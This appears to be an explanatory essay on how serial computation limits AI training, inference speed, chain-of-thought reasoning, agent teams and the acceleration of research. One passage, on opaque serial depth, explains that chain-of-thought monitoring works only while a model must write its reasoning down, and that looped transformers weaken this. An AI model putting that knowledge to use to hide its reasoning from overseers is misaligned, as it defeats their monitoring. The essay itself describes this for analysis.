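Electricity may limit a single site before communication does, so companies have begun to spread training over several sites. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft is connecting its Fairwater sites with a dedicated network, and a manager quoted in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

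Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a much larger hypothetical example, in which 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre join 23 sites in the eastern United States with 10 gigawatts of power between them. The sites train one model for 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP and 2,000 trillion tokens. Extrapolating from *Power Lines*, Epoch AI puts the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, training takes about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.

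Data parallelism is practical over this distance because the sites exchange gradients only once per update. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the gradients takes about 190 milliseconds more. Even if calculation stopped during the exchange, training would take less than 5 per cent longer. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over the same distance. A model with 120 layers would need 480 exchanges per update, which would take 11.5 seconds at 24 milliseconds each.

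The connections would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

This example shows that larger batches have moved the latency wall a long way. With 120 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, an update would need at least 4.3 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the time available. The example does not refute Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, because Epoch AI assumes that engineers have already solved the communication problems inside each site, and those problems cause the loss of efficiency.

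The best arrangement also depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that data parallelism between buildings worked better for models that use all their parameters for every token. In models with many experts, the gradients become so large that pipeline parallelism between buildings can be better. Meta plans training jobs with millions of GPUs, in regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart.

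### The delay in reinforcement learning

Training used to consist mainly of one enormous run on existing text. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a mixture of jobs that includes reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. Epoch AI expects these two jobs to take much of the compute of a 10-gigawatt cluster and notes that they are easier to run in parallel. A small group of GPUs can work on one attempt at a problem without exchanging data with the others until the attempt ends, which largely avoids the communication limits of a single large run.

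But reinforcement learning has its own serial chain. The model has to write each attempt one token at a time, because every token depends on the ones before it. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes, 200 times as long as an update in Epoch AI's example. If every update waits for a new set of attempts, 1,000 updates take at least 11.6 days and 10,000 take almost four months. More GPUs can produce more attempts at once, but they finish this chain sooner only if they also make the model write faster. Adding attempts to each update eventually brings diminishing returns, for the same reason as adding text to a batch.

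Attempts also vary in length. If most end within two minutes and one takes 17, many GPUs may sit idle until the last one finishes. Developers can avoid much of this waiting by starting new attempts immediately and updating the model before the longest ones finish. The late results then come from an older version of the model, so they are less reliable for updating the current one, and too many of them can make training unstable.

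Tasks that involve running software or experiments add delays that no AI chip can remove. If an agent needs a day to complete a task, three months leave time for only about 90 rounds in which the model tries such tasks and learns from the results.

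## Thinking speed, long reasoning and teams of AI agents

A trained model also writes its answers one token at a time, so it is much slower than you might expect from the clock rate of its chips. This weakens the popular argument that machine minds will think millions of times faster than people because chips switch millions of times faster than neurons.

### Neurons and chips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the peak speed of neurons, about 200 Hz, with that of a microprocessor, about 2 GHz, a ratio of ten million. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes the passage. Bostrom also imagined a copy of a human mind that ran a million times as fast as the original and could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

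The ratio compares one firing of a neuron with one clock cycle, but a mind needs enormous numbers of either. Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 operations per second. A 2 GHz core performing one operation per cycle would take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to do one second of the brain's work. Matching the brain's speed would take 50,000 such cores, and running a million times faster would take 50 billion. At that speed, a neural step of 5 milliseconds would have to finish in 5 nanoseconds, or ten clock cycles, and light travels only 1.5 metres in that time.

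In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out how few steps the brain needs. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can recognise a face in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds per step, that allows at most 100 steps in a row, so the brain must do a lot of work in parallel at each step. But even the brain is too small for some parallel methods. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* gives the example of vision, which starts with signals from more than a million cells in each eye. A method that used N² units for N inputs would need a trillion units, ten times the number of neurons in the brain.

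Bostrom accepted the 100-step limit and expected machines to gain most on tasks that need long chains of steps. One core of the M6 laptop can do a billion dependent additions in about a fifth of a second. A person doing one per second would need more than 30 years, so the machine is billions of times faster at this task. The core's fast clock gives it no such lead in recognising a face, because the brain does this in few steps.

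### Why language models write slowly

English text has about four tokens for every three words. People speak at about 150 words per minute and read silently at about 240, or 3.3 and 5.3 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's output speed as 62.2 tokens per second, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports 78.1 for DeepSeek's largest model. The fastest service for a leading model, described in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second.

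| | Tokens per second | Compared with silent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 3.3 | × 0.6 |
| Silent reading | 5.3 | × 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | × 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | × 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | × 140 |

These ratios are far from ten million, though they are only a rough guide to thinking speed because a token of a model's reasoning may contain more or less thought than a word in someone's head.

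A model calculates each token from all the earlier ones, including the one it has just written, so it can't start on token 501 before it has chosen token 500. (It reads a question much faster, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, as in training.) For each new token, the chips must also fetch every parameter they are going to use from memory. This sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of parameters used per token

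DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. If each parameter takes one byte, an H100 GPU, which can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, could read those 49 billion parameters at most 68 times per second. Eight GPUs sharing the reading could reach about 550 times per second, but they would have to exchange results in every layer.

The arithmetic units are almost idle while the chip fetches parameters, because one user's next token needs only one multiply-and-add per parameter. An H100 could do about 300 times as many in the time it takes to fetch that parameter. Companies therefore calculate the next tokens for many users together, using each fetched parameter for all of them. This greatly increases total throughput but doesn't give any user a faster answer.

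Faster memory reduces the wait. Ultrafast runs on Cerebras chips, which are as large as a whole silicon wafer and hold a type of memory that takes more space and costs more. The newsletter article *Cerebras* describes this memory as roughly 1,000 times faster at individual lookups than the memory in GPUs. OpenAI reports that Ultrafast produces output up to 14 times as fast as its standard service. Customers also pay extra for much smaller gains. The fast mode of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* runs at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price.

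Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units instead. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once, which it can do because the text to check already exists. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and then adds a token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per check is

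(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four guesses, each with an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, each check produces about 3.4 tokens. Unlimited guesses would raise this only to 5. The method speeds up predictable text the most, but the checks still have to run one after another.

### Written steps as serial depth

Slow, token-by-token writing also lets a model do more calculation in sequence than it could for a single token. The calculation for each token passes through the model's layers only once, however difficult the question is, and GPT-3 has 96 layers.

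*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys work that treats the transformer as a logic circuit in which each layer is one stage of parallel computation. With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using a reasonable number of gates, including gates that test whether most of their inputs are 1. The class includes addition and multiplication but, if standard conjectures are right, excludes problems that require a chain of steps that gets longer with the input.

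A chain of thought removes this limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. Over 1,000 tokens, GPT-3's calculation can pass through 96,000 layers in a row. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One layer was enough for adding numbers and taking the remainder, which is easy to split into parallel parts. The other tasks were combining a series of rearrangements, repeated squaring as in Rivest's puzzle, and computing the output of a logic circuit, which is P-complete. On these three, models that wrote out steps succeeded with few layers, while models that didn't needed many layers or failed.

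*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but makes a transformer significantly more capable on serial problems if it grows in proportion to the input.

These theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit, and they show what a model could compute with some choice of parameters, which training may never find. For models of a fixed size, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest serial computation a model can do without writing anything readable in between, and calculates upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. The paper is motivated by monitoring, because developers can inspect long reasoning only if the model has to write it down. Some designs weaken that requirement.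 A looped transformer, for example, sends its data through the same layers repeatedly, which adds serial depth without extra text. The company Thinking Machines released one in November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Direct evidence of a serial bottleneck in working models is harder to interpret. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites tests of OpenAI's early programming model Codex, whose success rate fell two- to threefold with each additional operation in a chain. At that rate, five more operations would cut it by a factor of 32 to 243. The paper attributes this to limited serial computation, but a model with a fixed chance of making a mistake at each operation would show the same pattern.

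### The serial scaling hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. It compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one that takes the same total work. Extra processors can fill in the easy puzzles at the same time, but in the hard one each number depends on the others.

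Part of their evidence comes from training simulated robots. On the hardest of three tasks, controlling a humanoid body, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. They also proved that diffusion models, which start with noise and refine it into an answer over many rounds, gain very little serial computation from those rounds when the answer has a fixed size and complexity. This would help explain why such models often stop improving after a modest number of rounds.

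Liu and colleagues admit that even if a problem is serial in its worst cases, a parallel method may solve most practical cases or get close enough to the right answer. This weakens some of their examples. They classify school mathematics as inherently serial because its general form is equivalent to evaluating an arithmetic circuit, but a typical school problem has fewer than ten steps, and a model with dozens of layers might handle that many without writing out any steps. The hypothesis is most convincing when the chain of steps is long, as in a simulation with millions of time steps.

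### One long attempt or many short ones

Someone with a fixed number of tokens to spend can buy one long chain of thought or many short ones, and the better choice depends on the task. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a task where long chains win overwhelmingly. The model has to find a route through a network with d junctions, at each of which the possible paths look alike. A model that they trained to write only the shortest route had to guess at each junction, and its chance of success was about

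1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

With five junctions, a short attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of success, so it would take about 1,770 of them to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A model trained to explore, back out of dead ends and try again solved every case in one long attempt.

Other comparisons mostly favour long chains when each step depends on the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a Gemma 3 model on long step-by-step tasks. Taking a majority vote among short answers barely helped, while spending the same number of tokens on reasoning gave substantial gains. In image generation, *UniT* (2026) found that four successive refinements matched the best of ten independent images. However, the ten images could all be generated at once, so the parallel method is better when time is short.

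Experiments on mathematics problems disagree about whether one longer chain of reasoning beats several parallel attempts. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck in which longer chains beat majority voting on an average of four mathematics tests, with equal numbers of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22 and 47 per cent more accurate than two methods of lengthening a single chain. The results probably differ because Aggarwal and Welleck trained their models to use a requested length, while the other study made models continue when they would otherwise have stopped. Long chains also do little to make up for missing knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that thinking for longer did not reliably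 improve answers to factual questions.

The value of repeated attempts seems easy to calculate. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one success and a hundred give 99.4 per cent. But attempts by one model are rarely independent, because they share its misconceptions. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance on half of a set of problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5 per cent, but a hundred attempts per problem will solve only half of them. METR found that GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, which suggests that problems a model cannot solve by repeated attempts are common.

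The formula also counts a right answer as a success even if nobody can tell that it is right. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If p is 5 per cent, then in every 100 attempts it accepts, on average, 5 right answers and 0.95 wrong ones. About 84 per cent of the accepted answers are therefore right, and more attempts don't raise that share. Majority voting needs no checker, but it fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Repeated attempts therefore work best where checking is easy and reliable, as it is for computer-checked proofs.

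### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Teams of agents combine long chains of reasoning with parallel attempts. The largest well-documented example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours. That comes to about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of one agent's time.

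That total is probably too high. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the 88 hours run from the launch of the first agents, and that the company moved others onto the problem from different ones during that time. The number of tokens measures the work more reliably. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would take one agent 66 years at Claude Fable 5.1's speed, or about five and a half years at 750 tokens per second.

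Several things made the work divisible. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a counterexample, and encouraged them to try different approaches. An agent could follow its own line of argument for a long time before it needed anything from the others. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent little of their effort communicating. Nobody had to wait for laboratory experiments, and a program could check the finished proof.

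Other parts of the work had to be done in order. A team of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, which could not have started from it any sooner, however many of them there were. OpenAI later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours after the first 88.

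Nobody measured how much faster the 10,000 agents were than a single agent, so we can't conclude that a century of agent time in 88 hours was a 10,000-fold speedup. Measuring the speedup would require giving the same problem to a single agent, or to teams of different sizes, and timing each. The 10,000 agents may have repeated one another's work or followed thousands of useless ideas that a single agent would have dropped. But a single agent might have stuck with a bad approach and never finished. OpenAI also switched to a better version of the model during the run, so the number of agents may not explain all the progress.

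Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

Controlled experiments with smaller teams show both gains and losses. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared teams and single agents that had the same tools and similar token budgets. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each action changed what was possible next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than one agent. In *CooperBench* (Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues, 2026), two agents that each added a feature to the same program succeeded about 30 per cent less often than one agent that added both.

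In 2025 Anthropic reported a larger gain, with a team of Claude models outscoring a single agent by 90 per cent on its internal test of research questions. But the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so much of the gain may have come from extra computation. All three studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models may make fewer mistakes in coordinating, but they would still have to wait for each other's results.

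### Research as a whole

Most research, unlike mathematical proof, needs experiments. *Superintelligence 6* summarises the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that faster thought would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. This is Amdahl's law applied to research. If thinking and writing take three quarters of a project's time and experiments take the rest, doing the thinking and writing 14 times as fast makes the whole project 3.3 times as fast, and doing them a million times as fast makes it 4 times as fast.

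The split between thinking and waiting can change, though. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly started a batch of experiments in the evening and looked at the results the next morning, but with Ultrafast are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. Faster researchers can also choose smaller experiments or analyse old results more thoroughly. How much waiting they can avoid depends on the field. A software test may take seconds, while a clinical trial can't finish until patients have had time to recover or fall ill.

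Adding researchers brings a further loss from duplicated work and poor coordination. The economist Charles Jones's growth equation for research represents this loss with an exponent, λ. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 researchers achieve only 100 times as much per year as one. If that value applied to the Navier–Stokes team, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would have matched one agent working for 8,800 hours, or about a year, instead of the century they would have matched with no loss. With λ at 0.75, they would have matched one agent working for about ten years. A single researcher who thought 10,000 times as fast would avoid this loss, because each idea could build on all the earlier ones, but would spend nearly all the time waiting for experiments.

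Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI agents. Copies of one model share its habits, so they may duplicate more work than people do, and OpenAI evidently thought it worth steering its groups towards different approaches. But copies can also exchange complete records of their work, which people rarely do. Ord thinks it plausible that each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers grows, because they can use one another's results, but he adds that duplication could easily cancel this gain. Human organisations offer limited guidance. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, found little evidence on how much more intelligent a group becomes as it adds people, and observed that companies and governments seem to move slowly compared with the people in them.

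Two figures from Anthropic suggest that such limits already matter but still leave room for a large acceleration. Its staff reported working about four times as fast with AI, while METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The figures come from different periods and measure different things. But if AI sped up two thirds of the research fourfold and left the other third unchanged, the research as a whole would go twice as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would then make it only three times as fast as before, unless AI also shortened the remaining third. People who expect rapid acceleration think AI will shorten it by taking over more of the work and planning experiments better. Sceptics think it consists mostly of training runs and other waiting that more thinking can't remove.
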